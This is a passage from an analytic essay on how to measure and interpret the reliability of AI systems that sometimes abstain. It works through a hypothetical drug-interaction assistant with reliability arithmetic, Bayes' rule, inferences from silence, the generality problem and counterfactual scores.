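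To calculate the rule's effect on reliability, List assumes that each of the *n* members has positive and negative reliability both equal to *r*, which is above one half, and that the members judge independently. The group affirms a true claim only if every member does, so its positive reliability is *r*ⁿ. It affirms a false claim only if every member does, which has probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so its negative reliability is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. As the group grows, its positive reliability approaches zero and its negative reliability approaches 100%.

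List plots curves for members who are right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With three such members, positive reliability is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 16%. Negative reliability is 1 − (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46), or about 90%. If the members never abstain, we can also work out how often the group says nothing and how often it is right when it speaks.

| Members | Positive reliability | Negative reliability | Claims on which the group is silent | Verdicts that are right |
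|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| 3 | 15.7% | 90.3% | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 83.3% |

The ten-member group's negative reliability looks excellent, but this is almost entirely because the group stays silent on false claims. It reaches a verdict on only about one claim in 400, and one in six of those verdicts is wrong. Its specificity is 0.2%, the same as its positive reliability.

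Three members who agree are right more often than one member alone, so the unanimity rule does gain something from their judgments. Majority voting with three members is right 56% of the time, on true and false claims alike, and never has to abstain. With 101 members the figure is about 79%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows, a result that goes back to Condorcet. List concludes that the unanimity rule is attractive only when a group mainly wants to avoid affirming falsehoods, as some juries do. Thompson (2011), in *Beyond Epistemic Democracy*, is more favourable, and counts a "negative reliability unanimity rule" among the procedures by which groups can track the truth, alongside majority rule and deference to an expert. One of Thompson's tests of success is whether a group avoids the incorrect option, which it can do by staying silent.

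All these figures assume that the members' errors are independent. Developers can apply a unanimity rule by asking one model the same question several times, or by asking several models, and having the system answer only if the replies agree. But copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors. In the extreme case, where all three members always give the same reply, the group would never be silent, its positive and negative reliability would both be 54%, and its agreement would be no better evidence than a single opinion. If the members shared only some of their errors, the group's reliability and rate of silence would usually fall between this case and the figures in the table. Bernhard (2015), in *Can We Know?*, a thesis on group belief, points out that human groups have the same problem when members deliberate together or judge from shared evidence.

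### Claims that depend on several others

Many claims are true only if several other claims are. List considers a conclusion that is true exactly when all of its *k* premises are true. If a person judges each premise separately with reliability *r*, and their errors are independent, they will recognise a true conclusion with probability *r*ᵏ. Someone who is 90% reliable on each of five premises will recognise a true conclusion only 59% of the time. To recognise one more than half the time, a person needs a reliability on each premise above about 71% with two premises and above about 79% with three.

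Negative reliability, by contrast, is higher on the conclusion than on each premise. If one of two premises is false, a member with *r* = 0.54 wrongly affirms the conclusion only by getting the true premise right and the false one wrong. The probability of this is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 25%, so the member's negative reliability on the conclusion is about 75%. Even if they never abstain, people who reason this way are poor at detecting true conclusions and better at avoiding false ones.

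The losses are greater when the system abstains. Suppose a patient takes three drugs, and the combination counts as safe only if each of the three possible pairs is safe. If A affirms each safe pair with a probability of 38%, independently of the others, it will affirm all three in only 5.5% of the cases where the combination is safe. Combining claims reduces the accuracy of its affirmations much less than it reduces coverage. If half of the pairs are safe, as in our field, each affirmation is correct 97.4% of the time, and three independent ones are all correct about 92.5% of the time.

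Independence is doubtful here too. A probably answers more questions about common drugs than about rare ones, so a patient on three common drugs may get three answers while a patient on three rare ones gets none. The 5.5% would then be too low as an average over all patients. Bernhard also mentions Cariani's more general doubt about whether it makes sense to calculate someone's reliability on a conclusion by multiplying their reliabilities on the premises. A person may have evidence for the conclusion that does not come from the premises. For example, a doctor could have seen hundreds of patients take the same three drugs without harm.

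### How far to believe an affirmation

Positive and negative reliability are probabilities of a verdict, given the truth. A user who has just received a verdict needs the probability that the claim is true, given that verdict. The word "reliability" can refer to either kind of probability, which can cause confusion. Bernhard reports that List and Philip Pettit, in a 2011 book, call the first kind "tracking" reliability, which is List's original notion, and the second "indicating" reliability. Each has a positive and a negative form. A's positive tracking reliability is 38%, but its positive indicating reliability, which is its precision, is 97.4%.

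Bernhard gives two formulations of negative indicating reliability. One is the probability that a claim is false given that the agent judges it false, and the other is the probability that it is false given that the agent does not judge it true. These are equivalent if nobody suspends judgment, which Bernhard assumes in a note to the calculation. For A, the two values differ widely. Of the 105 claims that A denies, 95 (90.5%) are false, while of the 805 that it does not affirm, 495 (61.5%) are false.

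Bayes' rule connects the two directions. Let *p* be the share of claims in the field that are true. The probability that an affirmed claim is true is the share of all claims that are true and affirmed, divided by the share that are affirmed at all:

(positive reliability × *p*) ÷ [(positive reliability × *p*) + (1 − negative reliability) × (1 − *p*)]

For A in our field, this is (0.38 × 0.5) ÷ [(0.38 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 0.5)], or 97.4%. The arithmetic is easier with odds. A is 38 times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one (38% ÷ 1%), so its affirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 38. If half the claims are true, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 38 to 1. If only 5% are true, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 38 to 19, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 66.7%. B's affirmation multiplies the odds by only about 5.7 (85% ÷ 15%).

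| Share of claims that are true | Probability that a claim is true if A affirms it | Probability that a claim is true if B affirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 90.5% | 58.6% |
| 5% | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| 1% | 27.7% | 5.4% |

In a field where true claims are rare, a third of A's affirmations may be false even though it affirms only 1% of false claims. False claims are so common there that even 1% of them is a large number compared with the few true ones. The table assumes that positive and negative reliability stay the same as the share of true claims changes, which may not hold if true claims are also harder to recognise where they are rarer.

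The multiplier depends only on the ratio between the rate at which the system affirms true claims and the rate at which it affirms false ones. If A affirmed half as many true claims and half as many false ones, its positive reliability would fall to 19%, but its affirmations would be as credible as before. Someone who knows this ratio can therefore ignore how often the system is silent when judging an affirmation.

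A low starting probability does not always make an affirmation less credible. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a fair lottery. Any particular result is extremely improbable beforehand, but only because it is so specific, and a witness who reports it loses no credibility. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion if the error rate we use is the probability of reporting that particular result by mistake. Consider a system that gives the correct date for 90% of birthdays and otherwise names one of the 364 wrong dates at random. The probability that somebody's birthday is 1 January is about 1 in 365, but the probability that the system names 1 January by mistake is also small, at about 1 in 3,640, and the two effects cancel. If the system says 1 January, the probability that it is right is 90%, the same as for any other date.

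The cancellation fails if the errors cluster on particular answers. If the system named 1 January every time it made a mistake, that answer would be correct only about 2.4% of the time, while all its other answers would be correct. Users would need to know the error rate for the particular answer they received.

McGrew also shows that a second independent witness can restore the credibility the first lost by reporting something improbable. In the field where 5% of claims are true, A's affirmation leaves the odds that a claim is true at 2 to 1. An affirmation from a second system with the same rates and unrelated errors would raise those odds to 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. As with the unanimity rule, the gain would shrink if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes.

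### What to conclude from silence

Silence can be evidence too. Logic textbooks call it a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, to conclude that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, also use Bayes' rule to show that the absence of an argument for a hypothesis can be a good argument against it under certain conditions.

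The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied an everyday form of this reasoning. *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken, 2012) quotes his description of someone who rejects a claim because they would already have heard about it if it were true. Whether this is good reasoning depends on what Goldberg calls the coverage reliability of the person's community. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She has seen nothing about it in the news, so she concludes that the claim is false.

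According to Goldberg, Victoria can know this only if five conditions hold. There must be a source that tends to report on such things. The source must be reliable at discovering and publishing them. Enough time must have passed for it to do so. It must have been silent, as far as Victoria has seen. Finally, it must be true that Victoria would have seen a report if there had been one. This condition would fail if her internet connection had been down.

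The same reasoning can go badly wrong. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* contrasts Victoria with Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s. A colleague tells Jim that the police keep stopping Black drivers in the neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim decides this is false because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the colleague is right, and racial injustice has made Jim's sources unreliable on this subject. Prejudice makes journalists less likely to report such things, and the unequal structure of society makes reports less likely to reach people like Jim. A newspaper that would certainly cover a war may miss what happens a few streets away, so readers cannot infer good coverage of one subject from good coverage of another.

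Coverage can also be poor for more ordinary reasons. Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, recalls a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the press had paid relatively little attention. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adds that news media do not promptly report small or esoteric changes in expert opinion. If a video claimed that the correct range for a certain measure of global warming was 2.45 to 3.98 degrees rather than 2.5 to 4, a viewer could not dismiss the claim merely because newspapers had not reported it. Levy also stresses that the inference from silence succeeds only if the sources do cover the subject. Victoria and Jim both make this inference, and neither can tell from the reasoning alone whether their sources meet that condition.

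In List's terms, the coverage that Goldberg requires is high positive reliability on the kind of claim in question. Suppose Victoria gives her colleague's claim a probability of 10%, and her newspapers would never report a war that had not begun. If they would report 99% of wars by the time she checks, their silence lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If they would report only 38%, their silence lowers it to about 6%, and she ought to keep checking.

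An AI system easily meets some of Goldberg's conditions. It exists, and a user who asks it a question directly will see the reply. It may fail the condition about time if it cannot search the web, because it then has no information about events after its training. System A certainly fails the reliable coverage condition, because it affirms only 38% of the true claims in its field.

Another reason to conclude less from A's silence than from a newspaper's is that A sometimes denies claims. Newspapers seldom print that a war has not started, so they are nearly always silent when nothing has happened. What we learn from A's silence depends on how often it declines true claims compared with false ones. It declines 300 of the 500 true claims, or 60%, and 400 of the 500 false ones, or 80%. Its silence therefore lowers the probability of a claim from 50% only to 300 ÷ 700, or about 43%, whereas a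 denial would lower it to about 9.5%. If A had declined true and false claims equally often, its silence would be no evidence, however much of the field it covered.

The figure changes if the pharmacist's software lists only the pairs that A affirms to be safe. A pair may be missing because A denied that it was safe or because A gave no verdict. Of the 805 missing pairs, 310 are safe, so a missing pair has a 38.5% probability of being safe, which is lower than after an explicit "I don't know" and much higher than after a denial. A pharmacist who took absence from the list as a warning would be wrong about nearly two in five of the missing pairs.

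It would help to know why the system declined. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* proposes that a source is often silent because what it wants its audience to believe conflicts with a constraint on what it may say, such as the need to be accurate. We can then infer that the source does not believe what it would have liked to say. If a salesman is eager to call a watch waterproof but will not lie, his silence when asked suggests that he does not believe it is. We have no comparable reason to think that A would prefer to affirm the claims it declines.

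A's silences could also have more than one cause. Suppose that a company filter blocks 250 true claims and 250 false ones regardless of their truth, and that A abstains on another 50 true claims and 150 false ones because it lacks confidence. A claim blocked by the filter would keep its original 50% probability of being true, while the probability for a claim that A declined from lack of confidence would fall to 25%. If users received the same refusal in both cases, they could conclude only that the probability was 43%. Labelling the refusals by cause would help, but the labels should come from the filter's records, because Meng and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a model's own label.

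## Over which claims should the rate be taken?

A's 95% accuracy on answered questions is an average over 300 answers, and its accuracy may vary widely between types of question. Suppose that 270 of the answers concern common drugs and 30 concern rare ones. A could get 267 right on common drugs (98.9%) but only 18 on rare ones (60%), for a total of 285 out of 300. A pharmacist who relied on the 95% figure would then underestimate A's accuracy on common drugs and greatly overestimate it on rare ones.

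If half of the answered questions concerned rare drugs, A's accuracy would fall to about 79%, even though A itself had not changed. Assuming that B is right 85% of the time in both groups, A would be less accurate than B once rare drugs made up more than about 36% of the answered questions.

The rate of right answers depends on how much weight each claim gets, as well as on the field chosen. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a model's accuracy as the probability that it correctly labels a random item from a given distribution, which specifies the possible items and how often each comes up. A test estimates accuracy only for the distribution that supplied its items, and the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold when users' items come from a different one. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*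 (2025) uses a similar definition and recommends routinely breaking accuracy down by sub-population.

When a system may abstain, the mix of answers can also differ from the mix of questions. Suppose that half of the field's 1,000 claims concern rare drugs. A answers 270 of the 500 claims about common drugs (54%) but only 30 of the 500 about rare ones (6%), so rare drugs account for half of the questions and a tenth of the answers. Nine in ten of a user's questions would have to concern rare drugs for half of the answers to concern them. A's average accuracy stays high because it rarely answers in the area where it is weak. This protects users, but an answer about a rare drug still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

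### The generality problem

Philosophers face a version of this difficulty even with a single belief. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. A process reliabilist asks how reliable the process behind this belief was. But the events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, and only a repeatable type of process has a success rate. These events belong to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by its distinctive look, which is more reliable. A third is naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails because most solid obstructions, unlike windows, are opaque.

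Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" until it specifies which type of belief-forming process matters. They also require a general principle for choosing that type. Without one, they argue, the theory is like claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then working out which features are suitable after seeing the results.

The same question arises for A's replies. Suppose A denies that two rare drugs are safe together. This reply is one of A's answers (95% right), one of its denials (90.5% right) and one of its answers about rare drugs (60% right).

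Conee and Feldman show that choosing the narrowest type makes reliability too easy to achieve, even though that type takes the most information into account. In one example, Jones counts the tiny notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm, because nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves with exactly that look, so if the relevant type includes only beliefs with exactly the same causes, Jones's numerology is as reliable as a botanist's expertise. In A's case, the narrowest type would contain a single reply, so its success rate would be either 100% or zero and would show only whether that reply is right.

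The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts at a solution. One uses the moderately detailed description that ordinary people tend to agree on, such as "by sight". Another, from Jack Lyons, specifies the mental procedure and the conditions that affect it, such as the lighting. Goldman doubts that we need a unique type. If Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her shots at the gym, a friend watching can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. That seems right, but the friend has seen her shoot only from her usual distances, so the conclusion still depends on an unstated range of shots.

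### Reliability near the case at hand

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, uses AI systems to argue that the rate should be taken over a restricted range. A user who cannot see an image might simply believe a computer's report that it contains a dog. The developers may have measured an accuracy above 90% on test images, but almost any such system is unreliable over all possible inputs, because many possible arrangements of pixels are nonsense and the system will usually label them anyway. Such systems can also fail on realistic pictures. One vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Systems can also become less reliable when the world changes, as those that forecast demand for products did during the pandemic.

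Even so, Buijsman argues, people can surely gain justified beliefs from such systems in situations where the systems work well. The relevant reliability must therefore be over a smaller set of inputs.

An opponent could keep the whole range of claims and narrow the process instead, for example to "believing the system about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that most accounts define process types by what happens in the believer's mind, and this user always does the same thing: read the output and believe it. James Beebe's account allows finer types because it divides a process wherever some factor changes its success rate. But critics have shown that this division continues until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Someone who multiplies by adding the two numbers gets 2 × 2 right, so their process would count as perfectly reliable for that one problem.

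Buijsman's own proposal restricts the range in two ways. The range should include beliefs with similar content, so a report of a hammer belongs with the system's other reports of hammers and with the hammers it missed. It should also include only inputs similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes, such as a slightly different face but not one with a third eye. The system's success within the range must also not be an accident, and training on similar cases is one way to ensure this.

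The proposal handles unequal performance well. Some programs that classify faces by gender were about 99% accurate for white men but as little as 65.3% accurate for other groups. On Buijsman's view, a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for an African American woman's. An alternative proposal, to measure reliability in normal circumstances, would mix the two groups, because classifying either face is a normal circumstance.

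Abstention complicates the argument in two ways. First, a system that declined every unfamiliar input could be accurate wherever it answered, even without a restricted range. Buijsman doubts that an "I don't know" option would achieve this, because models are poor at judging their own confidence, but that is a fact about particular systems and may change. Second, it is unclear whether a hammer counts as missed when the system abstains. Suppose system A affirms 190 true claims and 5 false ones, and denies 10 true ones. If only the denials count as misses, its success rate for affirmations is 190 out of 205, or about 93%. If 300 other true claims on which it abstained also count, the rate is 190 out of 505, or about 38%. Buijsman's examples do not settle which figure to use.

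### Who decides what is similar?

Buijsman suggests a mathematical measure of the distance between inputs, but somebody has to choose which features it uses. Drugs can be similar in their chemistry, in their effects or in how often doctors prescribe them. A new and rarely used statin resembles the common statins in its chemistry and effects, but it resembles the rare drugs in how often it is prescribed. A's accuracy near this case could therefore be 98.9% or 60%, depending on the features chosen. The measure needs to use whatever causes A to make mistakes. That might be how much A's training data contained about a drug, which users cannot see.

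*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI tools for lawyers, treats the question of which conditions change a tool's reliability as an open research problem. It recommends that evaluation systems support several competing ways of classifying tasks, so that users can choose the one that meets their needs. This flexibility is sensible for users, but it would also let a vendor choose whichever classification made its product look best.

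Buijsman tries to prevent this by requiring that the range have a minimum size and that we choose it without regard to how well the system performs there. The second requirement makes statistical sense because, as Grote and colleagues explain, developers who use the same data to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy tend to overestimate it. A vendor would introduce the same bias if it graded A's 300 answers, sorted them by topic and advertised the best topics, because some would have done well by luck. The vendor could avoid this by choosing the topics from one set of answers and measuring accuracy on another.

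Buijsman does not specify a minimum size for the set of claims, and this matters more when a system often declines to answer. If A answers only two of 40 claims about a family of drugs and gets both right, its local accuracy is 100%, but two answers are very little evidence that it is reliable. Buijsman also leaves the question of what makes success non-accidental to future work.

A local rate is still the best guide to whether to believe a particular reply. But a whole field contains many neighbourhoods, so to describe it we need all their local rates and a rule for combining them.

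### How much should each claim count?

The simplest rule gives every answered claim the same weight. Other rules weight claims by how often users ask about them or by how much harm an error would do. Another replaces the average with the rate for the weakest part of the field. The table applies these rules to accuracy on answered questions, again assuming that B is 85% accurate on both common and rare drugs.

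| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Every answered claim counts equally | 95% | 85% |
| By use, in a pharmacy where 2% of answers concern rare drugs | 98.1% | 85% |
| By use, in a clinic where 50% of answers concern rare drugs | 79.4% | 85% |
| By stakes, if answers about rare drugs count five times as much | 85% | 85% |
| Weakest part only | 60% | 85% |

Weighting by use is standard in software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines an operational profile as the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that a system meets in use. The probability of failure is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails. Two people who use the same program differently can therefore face different probabilities of failure.

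A classic study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the recorded faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of faults, like a score on a test full of deliberately hard questions, is a poor guide to how often users will encounter problems.

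Testers can still concentrate on hard cases if they correct for it afterwards. They might check 150 of A's answers about rare drugs and 150 about common ones, then weight the two results by how often each kind comes up in a particular pharmacy's records. General-purpose systems are harder to assess this way because, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues, AI agents have no fixed distribution of demands.

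Weighting claims by stakes requires somebody to put a number on harm. In the table, A and B tie if an answer about a rare drug matters five times as much as one about a common drug, and B does better if it matters more than that. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, instead raise the standard that the rate must meet when more is at stake. They use a well-known example in which someone sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and goes home. We may be willing to say that this person knows the bank will be open if little depends on it, but not if a missed deposit would be disastrous. By this reasoning, a rate of 95% could be enough for a minor side effect but too low for a fatal interaction.

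Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability is a property of the system and its user together. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. An officer who doesn't know that gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays on the map may form false beliefs from a display that a trained operator would read correctly. A's reliability could likewise depend on its user if some pharmacists double-check its answers about rare drugs and others do not.

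A worst-part standard suits users who cannot predict what they will need to ask, and it protects minorities whom an average would hide. But the result depends heavily on how finely we divide the field. If each claim is its own part, any system that makes a single mistake scores zero. Small parts can also look weak by chance. If a system were 95% accurate everywhere and we divided 300 of its answers into 30 groups of ten, we would expect two or three groups to score 80% or less. The parts therefore need to be reasonably large, and we have to choose them before seeing the results, as with Buijsman's ranges.

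### Rare but grave errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that after a sufficiently serious error, we should no longer call a system reliable, even if its success rate has barely changed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, and had been reliable judged by its success rate. It failed on Ariane 5 because a 64-bit number did not fit in a 16-bit space.

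Durán replies in defense of computational reliabilism, which applies process reliabilism to algorithms whose workings we cannot follow. The evidence for reliability includes technical tests, the soundness of the scientific ideas behind the algorithm and scrutiny by the relevant community.

In reply, Durán first asks whether the error was random or systematic. If it does not recur when we run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and our assessment can stand. If it does recur, we should find out what was wrong with our grounds for trust. If conditions have changed, as when people began to wear masks in front of face-recognition cameras, we should suspend our trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the system, rather than revoke it for good.

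Sometimes the grounds for trusting a system were wrong from the start. One neural network supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy, but no theory of crime supported it. In other cases a necessary check was missing. The program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. In such cases Durán relies on experts to examine the doubtful output and, if necessary, restore the trust that was initially lost.

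The test for randomness is weak for chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. If A gave a dangerous answer to some question one time in ten, asking twice more would fail to reproduce it 81% of the time, yet about one in ten users who asked it would receive that answer.

Suspending trust when conditions change is more persuasive, but it amounts to restricting the range. Durán similarly restricts the range for BenevolentAI, a system that identified an arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid. The drug can be dangerous for people with weakened immune systems, but Durán considers the system still reliable for everyone else. This helps users only if they can recognise the excluded cases in advance. A developer could call any system reliable by excluding each grave error after it happened.

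Weighting errors by harm is a more direct answer to Humphreys. Suppose that 14 of A's 15 errors each do one unit of harm and the last does 1,000, while B's 150 errors do one unit each. A then does 1,014 units of harm and B does 150, so B is safer despite making ten times as many mistakes. The grave error counts heavily, but the other answers still matter. However, a test of a few hundred questions may not contain any grave errors.

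### The period over which performance counts

Frise (2017) points out in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that success rates also change over time. Weather forecasting has improved with better technology and could get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Reliabilists rarely specify which period the rate should cover. Suppose A gave 1,000 answers before an update, 900 of them right, and has given 100 since, 98 of them right. Its accuracy is about 91% over its whole history but 98% since the update.

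Frise considers five rules for which period counts when judging reliability. Reliability might depend on the whole record so far, on performance around the present, on one fixed period or on the record up to some special date, or it might require that the record has never fallen below the threshold and never will. Frise argues that none of these rules works. If the distant future counts, for example, perception is reliable only if most people do not end up living in machines that feed them illusions. Anyone who knew that perception justifies beliefs could then work out by reasoning alone that this will not happen, which is absurd.

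A threshold creates another problem. If reliability required 95% accuracy, A would just qualify with 285 of its 300 answers correct, and its next mistake would disqualify it. An error about one pair of drugs would then stop all of A's earlier answers about unrelated pairs from justifying belief.

These problems are more serious for a theory of justification than for a pharmacist, who wants to predict A's next answers and can use the rate without any threshold. Past answers are a useful guide as long as the system and the questions stay much the same. Zhao therefore recommends that claims about reliability specify the version of the system, the users and conditions they cover, and the remaining uncertainty. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the measurement method needs a version too, because the rate of incidents depends partly on how evaluators look for them. New drugs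 are released every year, so A's 95% could go out of date even if nobody changed A.

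## Does accuracy on answered questions justify trust across the whole field?

Users who learn that A is right on 95% of the questions it answers could rely on it in three ways. They could believe an answer A has just given. They could plan their work assuming A will answer their next question. Or they could infer that A is reliable across the subject and would mostly be right on the questions it declines if forced to answer. The 95% figure supports believing an answer, under some conditions. The other two uses depend on facts the figure does not measure.

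| Way of relying on A | What the user needs to know | A's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Believing an answer it has given | Accuracy on answered questions of that type | 95% on average |
| Expecting an answer to the next question | Coverage of the questions the user will ask | 30% on average |
| Inferring what it would get right if made to answer | Accuracy on declined questions | Unknown |

### Believing an answer and expecting one

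Accuracy on answered questions is the right starting point for a user deciding whether to believe an answer, because it describes the group that the answer belongs to. The user also has to know that A is about as accurate on answers of this type as it is on average, which may be false for rare drugs. A must also have used the same abstention rule as it did in the test. If A replies "I don't know" and the user insists on a best guess, the guess concerns one of the 700 declined claims, so the 95% does not apply to it.

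Users can accidentally stop a model from abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain when its chance of being right fell below a threshold stated in the prompt. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, the model answered at least 93%. Accuracy measured without that line would not show how accurate the model was with it.

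Someone who expects an answer needs to know the system's coverage. A pharmacist whose questions resemble our field has a 30% chance of getting a verdict from A on the next claim, and a 28.5% chance of getting a correct one. Coverage varies widely between current systems. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight models abstained on questions about Arctic science when the correct answer was among the options. The rates ranged from 0% to 63%. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only about five percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

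Coverage also depends on the prompt. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, telling them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed how often they abstained. Small models may follow such instructions less well than the best current models, but for any model it is safest to apply a coverage figure only to the prompt that produced it.

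How often a system abstains also depends on the sources available to it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes AVA-AI, an assistant for development policy research that answers from a fixed collection of reports. It abstained 40% to 70% of the time when the collection held about 50 reports, and less than 10% of the time once it held more than 4,000. Someone who had learned early on not to expect an answer would have had to revise that view, even if AVA-AI's answers had been equally accurate throughout.

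### What the declined claims could hide

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives several examples of people who need to know how a system would have answered when it abstained. A customer may be choosing between two image-recognition services whose free versions decline some pictures and whose paid versions answer them all. A partly self-driving car may hand control back when it is uncertain, but what it would have done still matters if the driver is not paying attention. An agency may want to check whether a system that predicts reoffending is biased against certain groups, including in cases the system passes to a judge.

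Without further assumptions, we can infer very little from A's answers about how accurate it would be if it had to judge every claim. Its accuracy over the field would be 28.5% (285 ÷ 1,000) if it got all 700 declined claims wrong and 98.5% (985 ÷ 1,000) if it got them all right. B's 85% lies within this range, and A would match it by getting 565 of the 700 right, or about 81%. The range is 70 percentage points wide because A declined 70% of the claims. A bigger test would not narrow the range if A kept declining the same share, so this uncertainty is separate from sampling error.

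The bottom of the range is unlikely for true/false claims. To be wrong about all 700, A would need a lot of information about which verdicts were right and would have to choose the opposite every time. Tossing a coin for each would bring its overall accuracy to about 63.5%, although common misconceptions could take it lower. On open questions, such as birthdays, a system could easily get every declined question wrong.

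The most direct test is to make the system answer the questions it would decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first without an option to abstain and then with one. This showed how each model had answered the questions it later declined.

Studies that forced answers in this or a similar way differ on how often models can correctly answer questions they have declined. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B was right on about 11% of the questions it had declined, compared with 54% of those it had chosen to answer. In one of Moon's tests, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and 32% of its forced answers to them were right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that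 on questions where models had chosen "Unknown", they were right about 66% of the time when the prompt did not offer that option, compared with 50% for guessing. The models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the questions being unanswerable.

If A were also right on 66% of its declined claims, it would score 74.7% over the field, but forced results differ too much between models and tasks to apply any of them to A. The method of forcing an answer may also affect the answer, and Moon found that models sometimes changed their answers between prompts. A chatbot that declines may not have settled on any answer, in which case there is no single answer it would have given.

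### Why a good abstention rule makes the gap hard to fill

Customers often cannot make the system answer, so they have to estimate the missing results from the ones they can see. Statisticians face the same problem when people skip a survey question. Choe and colleagues treat each abstention as a missing prediction and use Donald Rubin's 1976 framework for missing data.

The easiest case is data "missing completely at random". If A declined claims at random, its 300 answers would be a fair sample of what it could do, and we could expect it to be right on 95% of the other 700 as well. Choe and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

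A weaker assumption is that data are "missing at random". Despite the name, the missing cases may differ systematically from the others, as long as things we can observe fully account for the difference. In our earlier split of the field into 500 claims about common drugs and 500 about rare ones, A is right on 98.9% of its 270 answers about common drugs and 60% of its 30 about rare ones. If A declines at random within each group, the same rates apply to the claims it declines, and its accuracy over the whole field would be 79.4%.

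This assumption fails if, within each group, A declines the claims it is most likely to get wrong, as it should under a good abstention rule. If A would be right on only 70% of the declined claims about common drugs and 50% of those about rare ones, its accuracy over the field would be 68.1%.

| How A chooses which claims to decline | Right on the 700 declined claims | Accuracy if A had to answer everything |
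|---|---|---|
| At random | 665 | 95% |
| At random within common drugs and within rare drugs | 509 | 79.4% |
| By declining the hardest claims within each group | 396 | 68.1% |

All three rows are consistent with A's 300 answers, but A would beat B only in the first. The better A is at identifying its likely mistakes, the less we can infer from its answers about the rest of the field.

Seeing A's confidence in each claim would help, because we could compare declined claims with answered ones on which A was equally confident. But if A declines everything below a fixed confidence threshold, there are no answered claims at those confidence levels.

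### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues call the missing quantity the counterfactual score, which is the average score a system would get if it could not abstain. They model an abstaining system as making a prediction for every input, then withholding it with some probability that may depend on the input and the prediction. If the score is accuracy, A's counterfactual score is unknown but lies between 28.5% and 98.5%.

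Choe and colleagues prove that we can recover this score from the visible answers under two conditions. One is that the scores are missing at random, given the input. They show that this always holds if the test questions are independent of the system's training data. The system has no access to the correct answer to a test question, so once we know the entire input, its decision to abstain gives us no further information about whether its prediction is right.

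This result is consistent with the drug example. The assumption failed there because we grouped claims only by how common the drugs were, whereas the proof compares claims that are alike in everything the system could have used, including whatever made it unsure.

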